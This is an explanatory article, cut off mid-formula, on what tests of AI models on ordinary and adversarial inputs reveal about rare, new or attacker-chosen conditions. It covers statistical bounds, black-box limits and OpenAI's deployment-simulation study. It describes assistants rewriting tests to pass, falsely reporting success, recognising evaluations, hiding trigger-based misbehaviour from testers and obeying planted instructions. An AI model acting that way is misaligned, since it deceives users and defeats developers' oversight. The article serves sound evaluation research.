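# Evaluating AI on deployment-like inputs: what it shows about behaviour elsewhere

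## What evaluators sample and what they want to know

Before releasing an AI model, a developer usually runs it on a large set of inputs and checks what it does. Some of these tests use inputs that resemble everyday use, or are taken from records of it, because the developer wants to know how the model will behave once customers have it. Such tests are informative about ordinary work, but it is much less clear what they show about the model's behaviour in conditions they rarely include.

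Suppose a developer is testing a new version of a coding assistant, a language model that can read and edit a customer's files and run commands. The developer picks 100,000 ordinary requests at random from last month's traffic, lets the new version carry out each one in a sealed-off copy of the customer's files, and looks for serious misconduct such as deleted data, leaked passwords or false claims that the code works. It finds none, and can reasonably conclude that such misconduct will be uncommon in ordinary work. But customers may care more about how the assistant behaves in other situations, such as when a payment system goes down at night and an exhausted engineer asks for any fix at all, when a criminal hides instructions in a file the assistant will read, or when, six months later, the developer lets the assistant change live systems without asking anyone. Evaluators therefore also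 want to know whether finding no misconduct in the sample is evidence about these situations.

### What a test observes

Every test draws on a test distribution, which is a range of inputs and how often each kind appears. The deployment distribution is the range of inputs the system receives in real use and how often it receives each kind. The developer of the coding assistant has tried to make the two match. Inputs or conditions that are rare or absent in the test distribution are off-distribution.

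A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, must then decide whether each output counts as misconduct, and it has to check the right evidence. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates the transcript of a test run (everything the model wrote and did) from the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). For example, an assistant can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. Evaluators usually check code by running the software's own tests, which catch a broken program but may miss a password copied to the wrong place. A result of "no misconduct in 100,000 requests" therefore means only that the grader recognised none.

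The developer's test is also a black-box evaluation, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) contrasts this with richer access, either to the model's internal workings or to information about how the developer built and trained it. An evaluator with neither has only the behaviour that the test produced. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests can bound misconduct within the tested regime but do not measure responses to inputs outside it.

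Information about training might help with those unmeasured responses. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, explains that modern models first learn to imitate enormous collections of human text, and that developers then use feedback and reward signals to push them towards outputs that seem more helpful. The training objective is what training rewards or penalises. If the coding assistant was rewarded whenever a program passed its tests, an evaluator has a specific reason to check whether it sometimes rewrites the tests instead of repairing the program. The evaluator might never have suspected this from a sample of ordinary requests.

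Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results describe its behaviour under test and may be wrong in either direction about its behaviour elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for signs of this recognition inside six models, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the probe scored above 0.7 for every model at its best layer when distinguishing test prompts from deployment prompts. The models therefore carry information about the difference, but a probe cannot show whether they act on it.

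### Rare, new and selected conditions

The three troubling occasions for the coding assistant fall outside the test for different reasons, and people often confuse them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the safety laboratory Redwood Research, lists all three as ways a model can fail after training has gone well: the domain may shift, an adversary may be present, or a failure may be too improbable to have been noticed.

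The night-time outage is a rare condition within the deployment distribution, and last month's traffic may contain a few examples. Suppose that one request in a million comes from an engineer trying to rescue a failing database that has no backup. A random sample of 100,000 requests will then contain 0.1 such requests on average, and about nine samples in ten will contain none, even though the sampling is fair. A common request can also lead to a rare failure, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may respond badly only once in a very large number of attempts. In both cases a larger sample would eventually reveal the problem, but it would take more work to run. A rare failure, in this sense, is one that real use will produce but that a test of ordinary size is unlikely to show.

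If an assistant has just been given permission to change live systems, no sample of last month's requests will show it working with that permission. Such changes are not always announced. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent Claude Code, found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top one in a thousand) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot fully explain it. Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Newcomers let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. A test built from October's requests would have measured a somewhat different product from the one in use by January, even with the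 same model.

The hidden instructions are a selected condition, meaning that someone chose the input because it causes failure. Past frequency is therefore a poor guide to how often such an input will appear. An attacker can try a thousand variants in private, keep the one that makes the assistant reveal its passwords, and plant it in every public code library within reach. An input that was absent from last month's traffic can become common within a day because the model handles it badly.

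*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses ε for the share of the test distribution on which a model behaves unsafely and δ for the share in deployment, and studies the case where δ is larger. This notation helps distinguish the three cases for the coding assistant. Under rare conditions, ε and δ are equal and very small, and the danger comes from the number of requests in real use. New conditions can raise δ without changing ε. Under selected conditions, δ depends on how hard an attacker tries. Collecting more ordinary requests will help a developer make progress on the outage, but very little on the new permission and almost none on the attacker.

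Real incidents can of course combine them. An attacker may wait for an outage, or exploit a permission that the assistant received last week.

### Why evaluators use both ordinary and adversarial tests

Despite these gaps, one reason to build a test from ordinary traffic is coverage. People who write test questions by hand have to think of the ways a model could go wrong, while real requests include uses that nobody at the company had imagined. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, make this case for OpenAI's practice of deployment simulation, which replays recorded conversations up to a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. They argue that with a representative sample, coverage mostly depends on drawing enough conversations and being able to detect the misbehaviour in them.

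A representative sample can also be used to estimate how often a model misbehaves. If 30 replies in 100,000 mislead the user, the developer can forecast a rate of about 0.03% after release and later compare the forecast with what happened. Deliberately difficult prompts don't provide this estimate. A model might fail on 40% of them and still rarely misbehave in practice, because users almost never send such prompts.

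Real requests also look less like tests. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of a model's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and asked it to identify which came from evaluations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. Many of these judgements seem to have been based on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a telltale name. The experiment measured how well a model could recognise tests when asked to, which is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour would be. Even so, the large gap is a good reason to prefer real requests when they are available.

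Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, gives up representativeness to find failures faster. The evaluator searches for inputs or situations that make the model fail, sometimes with the help of other AI agents (adversarial auditing). *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) compared adversarial search with random testing on simulated driving and a simulated walking humanoid. The adversarial search found failures with 198 times fewer samples in one case and 3,100 times fewer in the other. With random testing, reliably finding a single failure could take more resources than training the system.

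The Redwood project shows how much the two kinds of result can differ for one system. Ziegler and colleagues built a classifier to block story continuations in which a character is injured. On test data resembling its training material, the initial version let through 2 of 2,447 injurious passages. Contractors trying to fool that version took 20 minutes on average to write a passage that succeeded, or 13 minutes with a tool that suggested promising word changes. The comparison is rough because the team used a much stricter cut-off on the test data than when gathering adversarial examples for training. Still, a reader who saw only the low miss rate would have had no reason to expect contractors to find failures this quickly.

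Two in 2,447 estimates how often the filter misses an injury in ordinary material, while the 20 minutes measures the effort a determined person needs, so neither result corrects the other. An adversarial test that finds a failure proves that the failure is possible, but doesn't measure how often users will run into it. If the test finds nothing, the value of that result depends on the skill, time and access of the people searching. In a post of 3 December 2026 on measuring alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), OpenAI treats fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial search as answers to different questions, and concedes that it cannot put a model in every possible environment.

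### Low stakes and high stakes

How much this matters depends on how much harm a single failure can do. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain. Christiano wanted to separate the part of the alignment problem that involves finding a good training objective from the problem of making a model robust in every circumstance. The distinction between low and high stakes is also useful for deciding what a test needs to show.

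When the stakes are low, a developer can train on the decisions that arise without having to foresee the difficult ones. If the inputs change, the system may behave badly until retraining corrects it, but the damage in the meantime stays small. In Christiano's formal version, Uₜ(y) is the expected value if the system gives output y at step t and an aligned system makes every later decision. The largest difference in Uₜ between any two outputs is ρ, which is the most value that one decision can lose. The delay before the model can be trained on a given decision, counted in decisions, is k. The goal is for the total value over T decisions to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T.

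This should be achievable because the total shortfall is a sum of one-step differences. Uₜ assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, so the value left after the actual choice at step t equals the value of the aligned choice at step t + 1. When we add up the differences in value between aligned and actual choices, the intermediate terms therefore cancel, leaving exactly the gap between a fully aligned history and the real one. Training on each decision as it comes in reduces these one-step differences.

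Invented figures for the coding assistant show how useful the bound is. Ignoring the constant, the average shortfall per edit is at most ρk/√T. If a bad edit costs at most $10 and 1,000 edits go by before retraining takes effect, that limit is $1 over 100 million edits and ten cents over 10 billion. But if one command can destroy a customer's only database, worth $10 million, the limit over 100 million edits rises to $1 million per edit, which is too high for the guarantee to be of any use.

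Christiano acknowledges that the argument has weaknesses even when the stakes are low. It assumes a perfect objective, and its mathematical guarantee applies to convex problems, which do not include training neural networks, though he gives reasons to expect something similar for them. Low-stakes decisions can still cause harm together. If people cannot understand what their AI systems are doing, thousands of small decisions can make things worse without any one of them causing alarm. The definition of "low-stakes" also excludes systems that could corrupt their own retraining or seize resources quickly, because the argument depends on having time to correct them.

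In a high-stakes setting, that time is missing. Ziegler and colleagues define such a setting by a measure of average performance on the task and a kind of catastrophic failure that must never happen in deployment. Good average performance may be very weak evidence that the system will avoid such a failure. Developers currently use this category. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 lists "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as one of its three threat models, according to an overview on the forum LessWrong.

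The stakes of a model's errors depend as much on how it is deployed as on the model itself, and developers can sometimes lower them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a company might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use internally. In their outline, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. The company then takes out something like a research paper and resets everything. Training continues throughout. The argument holds only if serious sabotage would take many bad actions, more than the agent's error rate would allow in a single run. Buhl and colleagues say that two of their four main claims fail where one or two errors could do great harm. The remaining errors are then no longer tolerable, and retraining can no longer be relied on to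 keep the error rate steady as conditions change.

The coding assistant can fall on either side of this line. If it proposes edits that a programmer reviews, in a project with good backups, a mistake takes an afternoon to fix and becomes training data. If it has the password to a live database, it can make an irreversible mistake on its first day. Most current use seems closer to the first case. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions. Most were presumably trivial, but retraining comes too late for the few that were not, so the developer has to rely on evidence gathered beforehand.

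## What a clean test record proves about rare and new conditions

When a test finds no failures, simple statistics give an upper bound on the failure rate for inputs like those tested. The bound depends on the number of inputs and the quality of the grader. If the system later receives a different mix of inputs, the bound can be much higher, or there can be no bound at all.

### The rule of three

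Suppose the developer draws n requests independently from the test distribution, and the coding assistant has probability p of misbehaving on each. The probability that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). If p were above 3/n, a clean record would therefore occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n passes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Srivastava uses the same calculation to show that an evaluator needs 2,996 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand samples, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

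The developer's 100,000 clean requests thus give a failure rate ceiling of 3 in 100,000. A million clean conversations would lower it to 3 in a million, but a service that handles a billion similar conversations a day could still produce 3,000 failures a day. The developer would have to test 3 billion conversations without a failure, or three days of traffic, to lower the ceiling to one failure a day.

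The true rate may be far below the ceiling, or even zero. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test, so "95% confidence" does not mean that this probability is 95%.

The samples must also be independent. If the developer has the model answer each of 1,000 recorded conversations 100 times, the 100,000 replies are good evidence about those conversations. But for a failure that depends on what the user asked, the effective n is closer to 1,000, and the ceiling is closer to 3 in 1,000. Near-duplicate requests cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice.

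### When the grader misses failures

If the grader recognises a fraction s of all failures and never raises a false alarm, it reports failures at a rate of sp. A clean record limits sp, not p, to 3/n, so the ceiling on the true rate p is 3/(ns). In the example of a billion conversations a day, the ceiling rises from 3,000 failures a day to 6,000 if the grader catches half of all failures, and to 30,000 if it catches a tenth.

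False alarms can also hide real failures. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million conversations, and three real failures can easily be missed among that many flags. Someone has to check every flag before the developer can call the record clean.

Developers can estimate s by measuring the share of known failures that the grader catches. But the people who collected those failures probably missed ones subtle enough to escape the grader, so the estimate may be too high for the cases that matter most. The value of s can also differ between kinds of failure. If the grader never recognises a password copied to the wrong place, s is zero for that failure, and no number of clean requests can put an upper limit on how often it happens.

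### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers were doing these calculations long before language models existed. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

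In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to confirm such a rate. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

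Butler and Finelli also looked at whether a record of successful repairs could shorten the wait. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 repairs. But rarer bugs take longer to appear, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Testers can be confident in a repair only after the program has run for a long time without the repair causing a failure. A developer who finds misconduct, retrains the model and continues testing is in a similar position, because the clean requests from before the retraining were evidence about a different model.

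Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli asked what would happen if joint failures really came once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for a hundred years and most likely see none. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would think the system several hundred times safer than it was. The worry had some basis: when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. A clean test can be too short to check the very assumption that engineers use to extend its result. (Extrapolation has more to work with when testers can measure small failure probabilities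 on individual inputs, which a bare count of passes does not provide.)

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a year without failure justifies only a 50% expectation of another. By the same formula, an observer who had seen a million conversations without a failure would put the chance of at least one failure in the next million at 50%.

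An observer who starts with some knowledge can do better. In general, the chance that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ, where a and b describe the observer's earlier belief. The value of b is roughly the number of hours of clean running that the observer credits to the program in advance. If testers can run only 1,000 hours but need an even chance that the program will survive a million, nearly all of the million hours must come from b, so they have to be almost convinced before they begin. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this can be reasonable, but only if the earlier belief has its own scientific basis.

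Revisiting this work nearly twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about the testing equipment and the procedure for judging outputs mattered more. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Both remarks apply to language models. A developer can run a million conversations in parallel much more easily than an aircraft maker can fly a million flights, so the quality of the grader is likely to become the main limitation sooner.

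Kalra and Paddock asked the same question about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

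Estimating the failure rate takes much more testing than showing that it is below some limit. With x failures on record, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 failures. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. If the coding assistant misbehaved once in a million requests, a developer would have to test about 96 million requests to get the same precision.

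Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is very close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but Waymo accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, not by testing before release. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news report. The crash hardly suggests bad driving by the software, but even one fatal crash raises the distance that Kalra and Paddock's method requires for the same conclusion to about 435 million miles. The French technology site Clubic reported in September 2026, in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, that Waymo still has too few miles to separate out fatal crashes in its statistics.

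Evidence about more common failures arrives sooner. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, the rate was 68% lower overall, but it varied widely by city. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. If the same cars had driven more in Austin and less in Phoenix, the average might have been noticeably different.

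### When the mix of inputs changes

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a measure of a program's reliability holds only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. But evaluators who know how the two environments differ can sometimes apply part of a test result from one to the other.

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the test distribution, Q(x) its probability in deployment, and f(x) the chance that the model fails on it. The failure rate in the test is the sum of P(x)f(x) over all inputs, and the rate in deployment is the sum of Q(x)f(x). Each term of the deployment sum equals P(x)f(x) multiplied by the ratio Q(x)/P(x). If w is the largest value of this ratio for any input, no term can grow by more than a factor of w, and neither can the total:

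deployment failure rate ≤ w × test failure rate.

Suppose commands on a live database make up one in 10,000 requests in the test but one in 100 after release, and nothing else becomes more common by a larger factor. Then w is 100, and the ceiling from 100,000 clean requests rises from 0.003% to 0.3%. If these commands made up only one in a million test requests, w would be 10,000 and the ceiling would be 30%, which is too high to be of much use.

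For an input that never occurs in the test, P(x) is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the test gives no ceiling on failures there. Evaluators can still put a ceiling on the overall failure rate if they know what share of deployment such inputs make up. If the share is 1%, they can add one percentage point to the ceiling for everything else, to allow for the possibility that the model may fail on every one of those inputs.

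A low average failure rate may also not hold for an individual customer. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. An owner in a snowy region makes nearly every journey in conditions that the test hardly covered. Similarly, a customer of the coding assistant may send only requests of a kind that makes up one in 10,000 of ordinary traffic. The sample of 100,000 contains about ten of these, and ten clean results show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate for this customer is below 26%.

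The ratio is hard to calculate for language. Long requests almost never repeat exactly, so evaluators have to sort them into kinds and compare how common each kind is. They must then assume that the mix of requests within each kind stays the same. The mix matters because a command on a live database, for example, may be riskier when a tired engineer writes it during an outage than when a student writes it as an exercise. Anything that helps a model distinguish tests from real use is also part of the input. If some cues occur only in real use, the test results put no limit on what the model does when those cues are present.

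The total variation distance τ works better when inputs are missing. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. The deployment failure rate can exceed the test failure rate by at most τ, whichever inputs are responsible. But the resulting upper bound on the deployment failure rate can never be lower than τ. If 1% of traffic has changed since the test, the bound is at least 1%, even for failures that developers want to keep below one in a million.

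Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave a subtler version for domain adaptation, which means training a classifier on one kind of data and using it on another. They count only the differences between P and Q that matter to some chosen class H of models. For any classifier h in H, the bound is

R_dep(h) ≤ R_test(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

Here R_test and R_dep are the shares of inputs that a classifier gets wrong in the test and in deployment. The term ½d(P, Q) is the largest difference between how often two classifiers in H disagree under P and how often the same two disagree under Q. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of test and deployment error that a single classifier in H achieves.

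To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d(P, Q) higher in deployment than in the test, and in the test they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

For a narrow class of classifiers, ½d(P, Q) may be small even when the two sets of inputs look different, and researchers can estimate it from the inputs alone. The bound is less promising for large neural networks. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 could tell traditional tests from real use very reliably. For a class of models flexible enough to make the same distinction, ½d(P, Q) is at least 0.93, so the bound allows nearly any error rate in deployment. Measuring λ also requires knowing the right answers for deployment inputs.

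### A limit on black-box testing

These bounds show how much a test can guarantee. Srivastava proved that some errors are unavoidable no matter how an evaluator analyses the results.

The argument compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on a trigger set, the inputs on which its outputs are always recognisably different. The trigger set makes up a share ε of the test distribution and a larger share δ of deployment. The expected harm from an input, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by L between triggers and other inputs. An evaluator who does not know which model is under test draws m inputs at random from the test distribution, looks at the outputs and estimates the average harm in deployment.

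A single test input misses the trigger set with probability 1 − ε, so all m inputs miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. When this happens, both models produce the same evidence and the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both. But their true risks differ by at least δL, so the estimate must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. Srivastava concludes that for every method of estimation, there is at least one of the two models on which the expected error is no smaller than

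(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The published bound of δL/4 is conservative by a factor of two because the proof replaces the estimate with a yes-or-no guess between the two models. Averaging the errors for the two models directly would give δL/2.

Suppose that triggers make up one in a million of the coding assistant's test requests (ε = 0.000001) but one in a hundred after release (δ = 0.01), and that every trigger causes the maximum harm (L = 1). With 100,000 test requests, (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905. The minimum error is therefore 0.0025 × 0.905, or about 0.0023, which is almost a quarter of the total risk of 0.01. At a million requests a day, the safe model would cause no serious failures and the unsafe one 10,000. Any estimate based on the test would have an expected error of at least about 2,300 failures a day for at least one of the models. The ratio bound also allows for a large risk. Triggers are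 10,000 times as common in deployment as in the test, so a clean record of 100,000 requests is consistent with a failure rate of up to 30% in deployment.

More testing eventually solves the problem if the trigger sometimes occurs in the test distribution. Here, the chance of having missed every trigger falls to 5% after 3 million requests from that distribution, as the rule of three predicts. If the trigger never occurs in the test distribution, ε is zero, the factor (1 − ε)ᵐ stays at 1, and more random testing doesn't help.

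Srivastava also considers adaptive evaluators, who can choose each query after seeing the previous answers and can go outside the test distribution. Here the triggers are scattered over all possible inputs in a way that looks random, so every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one. The minimum error is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 0.0000002 with the figures above, or ten thousand times smaller than for random testing. The bound is so much weaker because the scattering makes triggers rare everywhere, including in deployment, where their expected share is also ε. The theorem therefore does not cover an adaptive search for triggers that are rare in tests and common in real use. The scattering also removes a skilled tester's main advantage, which is being able to follow up a near miss when failures occur on similar inputs. The adversarial searches on simulated driving and walking could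 not have beaten random testing if the failures had had no pattern.

A further theorem shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model could misbehave throughout deployment even though no black-box evaluator with realistic computing power could tell it from a safe one.

The last result is more hopeful. It applies to evaluators who can look inside the model with a probe that detects whether an input has activated the unsafe behaviour. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it catches, plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. According to Srivastava, these evaluators can estimate deployment risk to within an error r, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, from (18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η) samples. This number does not depend on how rare triggers are in the test.

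Telling a risk of 1% from zero requires r to be about 0.005. With a good probe (γ = 0.8) and η = 5%, the formula gives about 6.2 million samples. Even this may be too few, because the proof treats the average harm among flagged inputs as if it were computed from the whole sample, and flagged inputs may be a small part of it. The result also assumes that evaluators with a probe receive samples from deployment, which black-box evaluators never do, so the comparison does not isolate the value of looking inside the model. In the worked example, a black-box evaluator with a perfect grader and only 300 random requests from real use would have a 95% chance of catching the unsafe model.

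### Worst cases and likely cases

Srivastava states that the proofs construct worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary training produces anything like them. The proofs require two models that are indistinguishable outside the trigger set, but a real model with a serious fault might well show milder signs of it elsewhere. For example, a coding assistant that deletes data during an outage might overstep its instructions in smaller ways during less urgent work, which would give an evaluator who noticed a reason to look further.

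Still, the difference between ε and δ can have ordinary causes. Srivastava's examples are snow and a group of users who write in toxic language, and neither requires a model to hide anything. We would need data to find out how common such cases are, because this can't be derived from the theorems.

Engineers in other fields often have reason to expect a test result to hold in new conditions. If a bridge holds twice its normal load, it will very probably hold the normal load, because stress affects steel in a smooth and well-understood way. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks this smoothness, since one combination of events can cause a failure when slightly different combinations do not. Language models may be smoother than hand-written programs, but a developer who relies on this needs evidence for it.

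Counting kinds of situation instead of requests gives some evidence about new conditions. Suppose the 100,000 clean requests cover 60 kinds of work, with enough examples of each to reveal a frequent failure. If the next kind comes at random from the same population, the rule of three limits the chance that it will have frequent failures to about 3/60, or 5%. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar calculation for development methods. After n successes in n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which for 60 kinds of work is about 98%. Both figures give much weaker assurance than the limit of 3 in 100,000 from the same test. They also depend on the new case belonging to the same population, which Littlewood and Strigini considered very hard to establish for software. Whether it does is doubtful for the coding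 assistant once it has permission to change live systems, because none of the 60 kinds of work involved that permission.

The theorem for random testing also assumes that the two models are equally plausible. Suppose instead that an evaluator has good reason, perhaps from knowing how the developer trained the model, to put the chance of having the unsafe model at 0.1% before the test. After 100,000 clean requests, Bayes' rule lowers this to about 0.09%. An evaluator who started at 50% would end at 47.5%. In this example the test barely changes either estimate, so nearly all of the difference between the final estimates comes from what the evaluators believed beforehand.

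## Replaying real conversations to predict a new model's failures

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked how well a test on ordinary inputs predicts ordinary use. They forecast how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave, using deployment simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying recorded conversations, and then counted misbehaviour after release. Many of the forecasts for ordinary chat were close, but one was wrong by a factor of 21, and overall they were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

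### From recorded conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps. The team first picks user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. It then deletes everything after the chosen message in each conversation, and the remaining text is the prefix. For example, if someone has been discussing a rented flat with the old model and then asks it to look up the legal notice period, the prefix ends with that question and the team discards the old model's answer.

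Next, the new model answers the question in an environment as close as possible to the real product. Williams and colleagues write X → Y when model X completes prefixes from model Y's deployment, so GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2 means GPT-5.4 answers questions people originally put to GPT-5.2. In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has recorded.

The team then adds any new kinds of failure to its list, finalizes the grader instructions for each kind, and counts the failures of each kind. If 20 replies in 200,000 misstate what a tool returned, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones.

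The new model writes only one reply to each prefix, so the simulation doesn't show how the user would have reacted or how the conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the forecast and the rate measured after release will both be about half the true rate, and the forecast will look accurate. A close match is evidence that the simulation resembles deployment, but it is little evidence of whether the grader catches all the failures it should.

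### The design of the GPT-5 study

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The four releases gave the team three model changes to forecast. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Graders based on GPT-5 looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate speech or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. For these, the graders could read the model's chain of thought.

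The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, any conversation with an attached file, and all use of ChatGPT Enterprise (the version for businesses), the coding agent Codex, and the interface through which other companies build on the models. The main study would therefore have excluded the coding assistant in the earlier examples and much of the work in which a single mistake has serious consequences.

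For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the results could not have influenced the forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

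### Forecasting the direction of change

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts predicted this. The existing test uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine categories of disallowed content, so three changes of model gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

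Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no direction of change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, both little better than chance.

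Before release, a developer sees only the forecast, not which rates will actually change a lot, so the more useful measure is how often a forecast of a large change is right. Based on the published rates, which are rounded, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. This is still a good result, though the sample is small and one change of model can move several categories together.

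### Forecasting the rates themselves

The simulation also forecasts a rate for each misbehaviour. Across all 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7.

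The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any method that roughly identifies the common ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

The team had registered this no-change forecast as the main rival to its method. To compare them, it used the score

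−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

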